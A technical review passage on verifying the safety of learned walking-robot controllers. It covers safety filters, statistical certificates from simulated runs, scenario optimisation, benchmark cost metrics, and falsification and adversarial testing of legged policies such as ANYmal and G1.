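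Two valid conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose the humanoid is 0.1 metres from its line, with α = 2, and a person 0.1 metres behind it approaches at 0.5 metres per second. The line condition limits the humanoid's speed to 0.2 metres per second, but keeping clear of the person requires at least 0.3. If the value is learned, a third possibility is that the network wrongly rejects every action.

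When the conditions can't all be met, a common remedy is to let the solver violate one for a large penalty. Lee and colleagues mention this option but did not need it, because TOCABI's upper body has enough joints to satisfy all the conditions at once. They warn that a relaxed condition may no longer guarantee safety. Muraccioli and colleagues' method also loses its guarantee when the problem has no solution, and the robot then depends on backup measures.

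FAITH is designed for such cases. Zhang and colleagues define harm as how far any part of the robot reaches into a protected area, such as the space around a person. A network P(x, u) predicts the worst harm that will ever occur if the robot takes action u now and then acts as safely as it can. A second network, the filter, learns to output the action that minimises

‖u − π(x)‖² + λ ReLU(P(x, u) + δ)

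where δ is a safety margin. If some actions have P + δ ≤ 0, a well-trained filter with a large λ picks the one closest to the policy's. If none do, the second term is positive for every action, and minimising the sum means reducing the predicted harm. The same formula therefore covers both cases.

A short argument shows how close the result comes to the least possible harm. Let u* be the action with the lowest P, and u the action that minimises the sum. The sum at u is no larger than at u*, so

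λ(P(x, u) − P(x, u*)) ≤ ‖u* − π(x)‖² ≤ D²

where D is the largest distance between two allowed actions. The excess harm is at most D²/λ. For the standing robot, whose pressure point has a range of 0.2, λ = 100 would limit it to 0.0004.

If λ is too small, the filter is unsafe even where a safe action exists. If P falls by k for each unit of change in the action, the sum is smallest at a distance of λk/2 from the policy's action, so the filter corrects no further than that. One short control step usually has little effect on the outcome, so k is small and λ has to be large. In the tests with the simulated point, halving λ left 99.99% of runs safe, but cutting it to a quarter of its original value made almost every run unsafe.

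Zhang and colleagues also tested FAITH on a simulated G1 with 29 joints. The robot had to follow a walking command without entering protected areas, and in a harder version it was pushed at the start. They compared FAITH with a filter that treats the robot as a point and adjusts its velocity command. They ran each controller 4,096 times per task.

| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: average reward | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: average reward |
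|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Point model, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Point model, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Point model, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In ordinary walking, FAITH is as safe as the most cautious point-model filter and interferes less with the task. After a push, it leads that filter by 38 runs out of 4,096, a difference that could be due to chance. The point model does much better here than the unicycle models did among the phones and cables, probably because the robot as a whole only has to keep its distance from a large protected area on the floor.

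The reward is lower after a push because the robot lets itself fall away from the protected area when the push is too strong. Falling does not count as unsafe in these tests, although it is the main thing to avoid in the Gymnasium tasks.

Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee because of learning errors, the finite λ and the discounting used in training. They ran it on a real G1, which recovered from a light push and, after a strong one, fell away from the boxes that stood in for a person. They did not collect failure statistics.

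## Statistical certificates from simulated runs

To obtain a statistical certificate, an engineer simulates the robot in randomly drawn scenarios, each a start state with its disturbances. If no run breaks the safety rule, a short calculation shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of a violation is at most ε. The method requires neither a barrier function nor the robot's equations. Researchers have obtained such certificates for Humanoid, whose state space is far too large for the verifiers described earlier.

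### How many clean runs are enough

Let p be the unknown probability that a random scenario leads to a violation. If the runs are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a policy that is worse than the claim allows, p is greater than ε, so this probability is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer wants such a policy to pass with probability at most δ:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

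With ε and δ both at 1%, the right-hand side is 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 clean runs are enough.

| Largest violation probability ε | Risk of a false pass δ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 459 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 46,050 |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence by making δ ten thousand times smaller only triples the number of runs, while making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

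The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so 459 runs are enough for either a pendulum or Humanoid. In *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025) designed a controller with a statistical guarantee for an industrial model with 152 continuous and 38 discrete state variables. The search took a few hours on an ordinary workstation. The method also works for robots that make contact with the ground, because the engineer only has to simulate the contact.

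### What a clean record allows

A policy with ε = 1% may fail up to 10,000 times in a million episodes without contradicting its certificate. Rare failures are also hard to detect. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. A 1% certificate for this policy is correct, since its failure rate is only 0.01%. But if a thousand robots each ran 100 episodes a day with it, about ten would fall every day.

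The confidence level describes the test rather than the particular policy that passed it. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 policies that each fail in slightly more than 1% of scenarios. About ten of them will pass all 459 runs and receive false certificates, which is within the error rate that 99% confidence allows.

A Bayesian calculation does give a probability for the particular policy, but it requires assuming a distribution for p before the first run. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is assumed equally likely, 458 clean runs make it 99% probable that p is at most 1%. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used Bayesian estimates of this kind inside an evolutionary search, combining training and checking as the more recent work below does.

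An engineer who wants to tolerate one failure needs 662 runs instead of 459, and must decide this in advance. Suppose the engineer plans 459 runs, sees one failure, and then adds 203 runs to reach 662. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios can now pass with either no failures in the first 459 runs or one failure in all 662, so its chance of passing rises from 1% to 1.6%.

Measuring a failure probability takes many more runs than showing that it is small. Estimating a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value, with 99% confidence, takes about 66,000 runs. *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking* (Picchiami, 2024) compared two algorithms that decide during sampling when an estimate is accurate enough, using them to estimate the average pointing error of a model of the Apollo 11 lunar module's autopilot. In the most extreme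 case, the better algorithm needed 31 million fewer simulations.

### Evolutionary search with a sampling check

SMC-ES, a method by Curcio and colleagues, combines this kind of check with training. The name stands for statistical model checking, which tests a precisely stated property on random runs, and evolutionary strategies, which train a network without gradients.

The evolutionary part creates pairs of slightly altered policies. For each pair it draws a random change to all the network's weights, adds the change to one copy and subtracts it from the other. It simulates both copies and then shifts the original weights towards the one that scored better. The score is the reward minus a penalty for violations, and the algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty as it goes. The whole method repeats three steps:

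1. It searches for a policy that violates no constraint in a finite set of scenarios, and notes the lowest reward γ that the policy earns in any of them.
2. It draws new random scenarios and checks that the policy violates nothing and earns at least γ, less a small tolerance.
3. If every run passes, it returns the policy with its certificate. Otherwise it adds failed scenarios to the set and searches again.

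This resembles the loop in which a verifier returns counterexamples to a learner, but the check samples scenarios instead of covering every state. Each counterexample is also a whole scenario, which the program can replay exactly during training. The first search optimises the average over the scenarios, and later searches optimise the worst cases.

The scenarios in step 2 must be new. Training has already shaped the policy to succeed in the old ones, so finding no failures in those would be weak evidence about how it behaves in others.

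Curcio and colleagues use Esposito and colleagues' rule for when to stop sampling but do not restate it. They report that a policy must pass well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios, more than twice the 459 needed for a single check. The extra runs are useful because the loop may check many candidates, and each check is another chance for a bad policy to pass. If ten candidates each fail in 1% of scenarios, the chance that at least one passes a 459-run check is about 9.5%. With 1,000 runs, such a policy passes with probability 0.004%, so even 200 checks would keep the total risk below 1%.

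### Results on the walking robots

The certificate guarantees with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a reward below the stated bound. The table compares these reward bounds with the best published average reward among ten other algorithms. For the noise column, Curcio and colleagues trained and checked separate policies with random errors of about 1% in every sensor reading and motor command.

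| Task | SMC-ES reward bound | SMC-ES reward bound with noise | Best average of the other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 |

The Humanoid result is impressive because almost every run earns more than the best competing algorithm's average. On Ant, the bound is well below the best average. The comparison is approximate because the other algorithms' results come from several papers, some of which used different versions of the tasks.

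Training requires a lot of computation. Humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, which Curcio and colleagues estimate would be about 10,900 hours on one core. Four of the other algorithms need between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card. Almost all of this time is spent searching for a policy rather than on the final check.

On the velocity tasks, Curcio and colleagues also required that robots capable of falling stay upright. The next table compares SMC-ES with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, using published results. A cost of 20 means the robot exceeded the speed limit for an average of 20 steps per episode.

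| Velocity task | Cost, SMC-ES | Reward bound, SMC-ES | Cost, other algorithms | Average reward of the one with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0 | 6,288 | 0 to 59.85 | 6,621 |
| Ant | 0 | 3,016 | 3.63 to 23.56 | 3,157 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 3,099 | 3.72 to 20.15 | 3,072 |
| Hopper | 0 | 1,574 | 5.37 to 22.30 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,956 | 0 to 25.23 | 3,025 |
| Swimmer | 0 | 158 | 17.31 to 32.62 | 60 |

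SMC-ES reaches zero cost with little loss of reward. The other algorithms do not aim for zero cost, but two of them reached an average cost of zero on one task each, CPPO-PID on Humanoid and PPO-Lag on HalfCheetah. Curcio and colleagues also mark these results as unverified, but they took the numbers from the literature and did not run the sampling check on those policies, which might pass it.

### Testing published policies

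Curcio and colleagues did run the check on policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained networks. They checked only safety, without a bound on reward. Of the 25 policies available for the four walking tasks, 6 passed:

| Task | Policies tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4 | 0 |
| Ant | 7 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 7 | 1 |
| Hopper | 7 | 4 |

These policies come from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the robot earns a bonus for every step it stays healthy. The result suggests that this bonus often fails to produce a reliable gait, even in the standard tasks, where the robot starts from nearly the same state each time.

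It does not show that the other 19 policies fail in more than 1% of scenarios, because a single violation fails the check. A policy that falls in only 0.1% of scenarios would fail a check of 1,000 runs 63% of the time. The number of failures for each policy would have been more informative.

### What "formally verified" means here

Curcio and colleagues call their policies formally verified, but "statistically certified" would be more accurate. The exact problem is undecidable, which is a good reason to accept a weaker guarantee. They define one using ε and δ, and prove that every policy their algorithm returns satisfies it. Their theorem is about the reliability of random sampling and does not prove anything about the states that the sampled runs missed.

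The claim that the Humanoid never falls is also too strong. In the tasks without noise, runs differ only in their start state, which Gymnasium varies very little, so the certificate does not cover a Humanoid that starts from a deep lean or receives a hard push.

The certificate also covers only the 15 seconds of a Humanoid run, and more runs of the same length do not extend that period. For example, the drifting standing robot would pass a million 8-second runs started within a centimetre of the middle, although it eventually falls.

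### Choosing something from the same runs

The formula that gives 459 runs assumes that the engineer fixed everything before sampling. Scenario optimisation covers cases where the engineer also uses the sampled runs to choose something.

Suppose random pushes disturb the standing robot. An engineer simulates 459 runs of 20 seconds, records how far the capture point moves from the middle in each, and calls the largest of these distances r. With 99% confidence, the capture point will go beyond r in at most 1% of new runs. This holds even though the engineer chose r after seeing the data, because the theory allows for choosing a single number this way.

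The general theorem concerns d adjustable numbers and N independent scenarios, of which the engineer may discard k that cause trouble. The violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one adjustable number and no discarded scenarios, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which is the formula for clean runs. With two adjustable numbers, N rises from 459 to 662, exactly as it does for one tolerated failure.

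This theorem requires independent scenarios and a convex optimisation problem, which roughly means that any mixture of two acceptable solutions must also be acceptable. This is true of r but usually not of a neural network's weights. Even if the weights met this condition, a network with 5,000 of them would need more than 500,000 scenarios for ε = 1%. SMC-ES therefore checks each finished policy on new scenarios instead.

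### Conformal prediction

Wan and colleagues explain that conformal prediction runs a predictor on separate data with known outcomes, records the errors, and uses a high quantile of them as the margin around later predictions.

If we predict that the standing robot stays exactly in the middle, the error of each run is the furthest the robot gets from the middle. After n runs, the next run's error is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 errors, so it exceeds the previous maximum with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Getting this probability down to 1% takes 99 runs.

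Scenario optimisation needed 459 runs, compared with 99 for conformal prediction, because it makes a stronger claim. The 1% from conformal prediction is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that could have been drawn. If the runs drawn happen to be mild, their maximum is too low, and later runs exceed it more often. The chance that the true probability of exceeding it is above 1% can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With 459 runs, this chance is at most about 1%.

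The runs must be exchangeable, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence and means that their order carries no information. Separate runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, but successive states within one run generally are not, because each state depends on the one before.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies both methods to neural reachable tubes, which are learned estimates of the states from which a system can reach the unsafe set. With either method, the guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from the sampling distribution, so a particular state may still be an exception.

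### Barrier certificates fitted to sampled runs

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, fit barrier certificates to sampled runs of Ant and CartPole. Their policies receive images of the robot. A second network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers z from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. The barrier is a linear function of this list:

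B(z) = w · z + b

Prashant and Easwaran simulate 1,000 runs, label each one safe or unsafe, and fit two functions to the labels, one for a conservative safe region and one for a more permissive region. The scenario theorem gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, with δ = 0.001. They call the result a probably approximate barrier certificate. Unlike an ordinary barrier certificate, it does not prove that the robot stays in either region.

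The policy's behaviour is uncertain in the gap between the two regions. Prashant and Easwaran look for start states that lead there and continue training from those. This narrowed the bounds from 11–41% to 9–18% for Ant and from 21–48% to 10–15% for CartPole. The same amount of additional ordinary training left the upper bound at 45% for Ant and 43% for CartPole.

A policy that may fail in 18% of runs is far from safe. Simply counting violations would also give tighter bounds than the first ones for Ant. If 250 of the 1,000 runs had violated the rule, a standard 99.9% confidence interval would extend only from about 21% to 30%. The barrier is useful because it helps locate the dangerous states, which a count cannot do.

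The published bounds may also be too optimistic. To calculate them, Prashant and Easwaran use a simplified formula that they derive from the scenario theorem:

ε ≥ (k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N

With one adjustable number and no violations, the formula gives ε = 0 after any number of runs, whereas the theorem gives 0.69% after 1,000 runs. The formula also omits the theorem's first factor, which becomes very large when k and d are both well above 1. With 50 discarded runs and 10 adjustable numbers, the formula gives 8.8%, while the theorem gives about 13%. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies, because the barrier condition covers only states inside the region, and the region changes with w and b. This can make the problem non-convex even though B is linear.

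Prashant and Easwaran assume that every start state lies inside both regions. They also assume that the runs sampled during training are representative of those in deployment, and call this assumption trivial.

### When the scenarios or the policy change

That assumption is often the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a robot always falls from one kind of start, which makes up 0.1% of the simulated scenarios. A set of 459 runs has a 63% chance of missing it, and a certificate with ε = 1% is then correct for the simulated scenarios. But if that start makes up 20% of the situations the robot meets in use, the robot falls at least 20% of the time.

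If an engineer can show that no scenario is more than r times as likely in use as in the simulation, the violation probability in use is at most rε. For example, if the certificate gives ε = 1% and r is 5, the bound is 5%. The bound fails if the robot can meet situations that the simulation never produces.

Retraining causes a similar problem, because the certified runs came from the old policy. *SPoRt* (2025) transfers a guarantee from one policy to another. It bounds a safe base policy's violation probability with the scenario approach and limits how far a new policy may depart from that base. Both policies must be stochastic, because the method compares how likely each is to take a given action.

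A simple version of the bound comes from multiplying probabilities along a run. If the new policy is never more than *a* times as likely as the base policy to take a given action, then any given run of *T* steps is at most *aᵀ* times as likely under the new policy. If the base policy's violation probability is at most ε, the new policy's is therefore at most *aᵀ*ε.

This allows some freedom in short tasks. If the base policy has ε = 1% and the engineer accepts 10% for the new one, each action may become up to 12% more likely over 20 steps. Over the 1,000 steps of a walking task, each action may become only 0.23% more likely, which leaves almost no room for a different gait. For a substantially retrained walking policy, sampling new runs and issuing a new certificate is usually easier.

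## Comparing proofs with safety tests

Researchers who train walking policies usually test them rather than prove anything about them. The table compares barrier certificates, supermartingale bounds and statistical certificates with two common kinds of test. A benchmark score is an average over simulated episodes of a standard task. Falsification is a search for a start state or disturbance that makes the controller fail.

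| Claim | Start states | Duration | Disturbances | Model assumed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound barrier certificate | every state with h ≥ 0 | unlimited | all those within a stated limit | equations of motion | certain, for the model |
| Supermartingale bound | every state in the start set | N steps, or unlimited if c = 0 | random, with a known distribution | equations and the distribution | certain that the failure probability is below the bound |
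| Statistical certificate | random draws, of which a share ε may fail | one run | random draws | a simulator | 1 − δ |
| Benchmark score | random draws, usually close together | one run | often none | a simulator | usually not stated |
| Falsification | any the search tries | one run | any the search tries, within limits | a simulator | certain if it finds a failure, none if it doesn't |

A control barrier function has no row because, without a filter, it does not restrict what the policy does.

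In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) enlarge the start region of a statistical certificate step by step during training and use the region's final size to measure the policy's quality.

### How benchmarks score safety

In Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, the standard score is the cost of an episode, which is the number of steps, out of up to 1,000, in which the robot exceeds the speed limit. This cost is averaged over test episodes and a few training seeds, which supply different random numbers during training and so produce different networks. A policy counts as safe if its mean cost is within a budget. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the common budget of 25 for Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, which allows a robot to break the speed limit in an average of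 2.5% of the steps in 1,000-step episodes.

Many algorithms end up using the whole budget. A Lagrangian method maximises

mean reward − λ (mean cost − 25)

and raises the penalty λ while the mean cost is above 25. Below 25 the penalty eases off, and since a faster robot earns more, the cost tends to settle near the budget. In *CRAX* (2026), which trained Ant this way in two simulators with ten seeds, the cost oscillated around 25 in both.

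The mean also hides how the violations are distributed. Consider two policies for a velocity task, each tested in 100 episodes:

- Policy A exceeds the limit for 20 steps in every episode.
- Policy B never exceeds it in 98 episodes and exceeds it for all 1,000 steps in the other two.

Policies A and B both pass the safety test with a mean cost of 20, but the average cost of the worst ten episodes is 20 for A and 200 for B. B looks better by the share of episodes with any violation, which is 2% for B and 100% for A. Which policy is more dangerous depends on whether a brief violation does any harm, and that can't be determined from the mean cost. A short test might miss B's problem, because ten episodes contain no violation about 82% of the time.

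*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach goals or buttons without touching hazards. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes and counted as tail-safe if its ten worst episodes had a mean cost of at most 25. No policy met this limit, and the means for the worst ten episodes were between 4.4 and 18.2 times too high. Most policies also exceeded the limit across all episodes, so the usual test of mean cost would already have rejected them. The exception was CPO on the task PointGoal1, with a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst ten episodes. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

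With stricter penalties on PointGoal1, the reward fell towards zero while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two locomotion tasks with severe tails, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded, which is easier when the robot must obey a speed limit than when it must cross a floor full of hazards. A policy whose worst tenth is within budget may still have one episode in a hundred with a cost of 250.

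Averaging over seeds can also hide an unsafe network. If four networks have a cost of 0 and a fifth has a cost of 100, the algorithm's score is 20, even though a robot would run only one of the five. The score therefore describes a training method rather than one closed loop, which is what a certificate covers. *SB-TRPO* reports a safety probability for each algorithm, which is closer to what a statistical certificate bounds, but that probability is also an average over five seeds.

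The velocity tasks do not count falling as a cost. A fall ends the episode, so a Hopper that topples over before it reaches the speed limit gets a perfect safety score. Readers can detect the failure only if they also check the reward, which would be low.

### Searching for failures

A falsifier usually minimises a margin that is positive when a run obeys the safety rule and negative when it breaks the rule. For the standing robot, the margin could be 0.2 metres minus the largest distance between the capture point and the middle of the feet during the run.

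Suppose a push can shift the capture point by up to 2.5 millimetres in either direction at every 0.02-second control step. The two-neuron policy with weights of 1.5 can move the capture point back by at most 2.06 millimetres per step. If every push is forwards and at full strength, a robot that starts in the middle falls after about 2.1 seconds.

**Random search** draws each push at random. The pushes mostly cancel out, and fewer than one 20-second run in a million ends in a fall, so a search of several thousand runs would almost certainly find no falls.

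**Gradient search** calculates how the margin would change if each push changed slightly. Here a stronger forward push always moves the capture point further forwards, so the search soon raises every push to its limit and finds the fall. The common version, projected gradient descent (PGD), resets any value beyond its limit to that limit. Gradients are less reliable for a robot whose feet hit the ground, because a tiny change in a push can change which foot lands first.

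An engineer can use the same search on a certificate's conditions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) used a PGD search to check certificates of stability where a formal proof required too much computation. The PGD check is weaker than a proof but scales better to large systems. It still failed on the hardest system, which had 12 state variables.

**A learned adversary** is a second neural network that observes the robot and chooses the disturbance at every step. Reinforcement learning trains it to make the robot fall. Unlike a fixed sequence of pushes, it can react to what the robot does, and training it doesn't require gradients from the simulator.

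**Adaptive stress testing** looks for the most likely failure. Ritchie Lee introduced the method in detail in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) and applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)  subject to  sₜ ∈ E

where the a's are the disturbances, the s's are the resulting states and E is the set of failures. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the chosen disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. A reinforcement learning program or a tree search uses both to choose the next disturbance.

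The likelihood of a failure matters when disturbances have no upper limit. If pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, a single push from the middle would have to exceed 100 millimetres, or 33 standard deviations, to make a fall unavoidable. About 60 forward pushes of 3 millimetres have the same effect. Such a series is very unlikely, but far more likely than the single push, so an engineer can learn more from it about how the robot might really fall.

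ARCH-COMP has a category for falsifiers. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), it scores them by how often they find a failure and how many simulations they need. In the 2025 edition, each tool had ten attempts per safety rule, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists the test systems, which include a car's gearbox, an F-16 and a steam condenser, but no legged robot. The paper also includes random search in its comparison, as a baseline for judging whether a more sophisticated search is worth using.

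A falsifier's success rate does not estimate how often the robot fails in normal use, because the search deliberately favours bad scenarios. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that falsifiers usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. Importance sampling can correct for the search's preference if the search draws its scenarios at random from a known distribution. The estimated failure probability is then

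(1/N) Σ Wᵢ · (1 if run i fails, otherwise 0)

where Wᵢ is the scenario's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the search. If the search draws a certain start 100 times as often as normal, each fall from it counts as a hundredth of a fall. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives an example where this is useful. Its policy for the four-legged Go2 fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so collecting 100 failures by ordinary sampling would take about 280,000 runs.

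### Attacks on learned walking policies

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared random tests with a learned adversary on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first target was a simple policy without vision, walking on flat simulated ground at 0.4 metres per second. The adversary could push the torso with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Its reward penalised every step on which the robot had not failed, and further terms encouraged tilting, shaking and excessive torques. Another penalty kept the pushes smooth, because an unrestricted adversary tends to switch between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do.

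Four standard tests used the same range of forces: a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a brief impact. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary caused one every time. These results are compatible because 1,000 trials without a failure show, with 99% confidence, only that the failure probability under that kind of random push is below 0.46%. They don't show what happens when the pushes respond to the robot's movements.

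People did little better than random pushes at toppling the simulated robot. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to do it by joystick, and three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to similar information and five actions a second needed 1.38 seconds.

The second target was a far more robust policy that had served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The adversary could falsify the robot's measured orientation by up to 3 degrees, issue walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and apply 15 newtons to the feet. No single type of attack made the robot fall in simulation, but any two together did. False orientations combined with the adversary's commands also destabilised the real robot, which the operators stopped just before it hit the ground. With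 orientation errors of at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in simulation and in reality. The danger is realistic, because Shi and colleagues measured errors of almost 3 degrees in the robot's own orientation estimate on a flat indoor floor.

The attack also depended on a suitable definition of failure. When the adversary's reward was the negative of the walking policy's reward, the adversary learned to make the robot follow commands badly but not to make it fall.

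Shi and colleagues then retrained the robust policy, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries could not topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. This is an improvement, but the failed attacks do not prove that the policy is safe. In an earlier experiment, they had retrained the simple policy against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. A new adversary that could push both ways made it fall again by pushing mostly from the other side.

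More recent work extends the approach to other robots and disturbances. In *Keep on Going* (2025), an adversary attacks walking and whole-body policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid during training. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) searches for difficult terrain instead of pushes. It keeps a varied collection of terrains sorted by the type of failure they cause, which helps avoid the problem of a single adversary settling on one kind of attack.

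Simulation time is the main constraint in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026). Its method used 30 test scenarios for a four-legged robot, ten chosen at random and twenty chosen using a model fitted to the earlier results. It found more varied failures than random search or another selective method, and the model identified two mirror-image weaknesses in the robot's sideways motion and turning. The comparison used only two seeds, and "failure" meant following the commanded velocity badly, whether or not the robot fell.

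Companies that sell walking robots also have to deal with rare failures. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, report from the manufacturer ANYbotics that serious failures can persist even when average performance is high. They train a network to predict future safety costs and let the robot practise more often on the terrains and events where it predicts the highest costs. They applied the method to two production systems.

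### Proofs and simulations of the same system

No walking policy seems to have a full certificate, so no published work appears to compare a walking policy's certified region with the region found safe in simulation. The comparison has to use smaller systems, where the gap between the two regions has several causes.

For the standing robot, the certificate h = 0.0064 − ξ² covers ±0.08 metres, while simulated runs without pushes stay safe from any starting point within ±0.1 metres. The certificate is therefore conservative by 0.02 metres on each side. The supermartingale bound of 2% for random pushes was also conservative.

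A certificate can also fail even though the robot is safe. Under the policy with three extra neurons, a capture point that starts at 0.079 metres leaves the certificate's region of ±0.08. In simulation, it moves out to 0.082 and stays there, far from 0.2, where the robot would fall. The certificate failed because the edge of its region was badly placed, and h = 0.0081 − ξ², which covers ±0.09, is a valid certificate for the same policy with α = 9.

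Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, can tell how often an inconclusive check hides a real error. They tested 24 neural certificates for systems with two to six state variables and no separate policy network. Their method finds every linear piece of the network that the edge of the region crosses and checks whether the state can move outwards there. An optimisation program looks for a state where this happens, which would disprove the certificate. If it finds none, that result is conclusive for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, the solver dReal then tries to prove that no such state exists. They also ran the same certificates through a 2023 verifier that can confirm a certificate but not refute one.

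| Result of the 2023 verifier | Certificates | Actually valid | Actually invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Unknown | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Crashed | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Nine of the 13 "unknown" results therefore came from the verifier being overly conservative, and the other four came from certificates that were wrong. An engineer who blamed the verifier for every "unknown" would have been mistaken about a third of the time. These systems are small and specially chosen, so the proportion may be quite different for a robot.

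*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) includes examples of both an unsafe controller and an overly cautious safety calculation. In one test, a learned control barrier function served as a safety filter for a simulated unicycle avoiding an obstacle. Training had enforced the barrier conditions only at sampled states, and just 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. The paper proves that its own controller keeps every run from the same start set safe. On a larger network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, however, the calculated set of reachable states grew without limit while the simulated runs stayed within bounds, so the calculation alone would have led someone to reject a planner that showed no sign of danger.

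Simulations without violations don't prove that a system is safe. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports no violations in 500 simulated runs of a small linear system and describes the system as 100% safe. Those runs show only, with 99% confidence, that the probability of a violation is below 0.92%. When the researchers added an obstacle, 6 of 500 runs hit it.

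When a verifier returns a counterexample, the easiest next step is to simulate from that state. If the robot falls, the policy needs repair; if it recovers, the certificate probably needs a different shape or a larger region. A falsifier can concentrate its search in cells the verifier marks "unknown", which come with no particular state to try.

### Wrong rules and rare states

The designer chooses the safety rule used in a proof, and the proof can't show that the rule is bad. For example, Gymnasium's Ant has no tilt limit, so a valid certificate could count an Ant on its back as safe. Anyone who watched a single simulated run would notice the mistake. Wan and colleagues argue more generally that formal checks are credible only when the rule, the state estimates and the assumed dynamics match the task.

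ANYmal's orientation errors show how a proof can rest on a wrong assumption about state estimates. A proof that assumed exact measurements could have been correct for the model even though the real robot fell at an error of 3 degrees. Motion-capture measurements revealed how large the errors were, and the attack on the real robot showed that such errors could make it fall.

Tests in a simulator share some of these weaknesses. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained policies for ANYmal in a neural network that imitates physics. Further training made the network's short-term predictions more accurate, but policies trained in it stopped walking. Of the 27 policies that failed, 21 fell in more than half of their test episodes. The small prediction error therefore did not show that the simulator was good, and only running the policies outside it exposed the problem.

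Unlike a test, a proof covers combinations nobody would think to try. Suppose the pushes on the standing robot are at most 2 millimetres per step instead of 2.5. If the capture point starts anywhere within ±66.7 millimetres, the policy brings it to within ±64.6, and the push can then move it no further than ±66.6. That is still inside the starting range, so the same argument applies at every later step and covers every possible sequence of pushes for unlimited time. No number of simulated attacks could establish this. But if the real pushes reach 2.5 millimetres, the proof no longer applies, and a simulated attack would show within seconds that the robot can fall.

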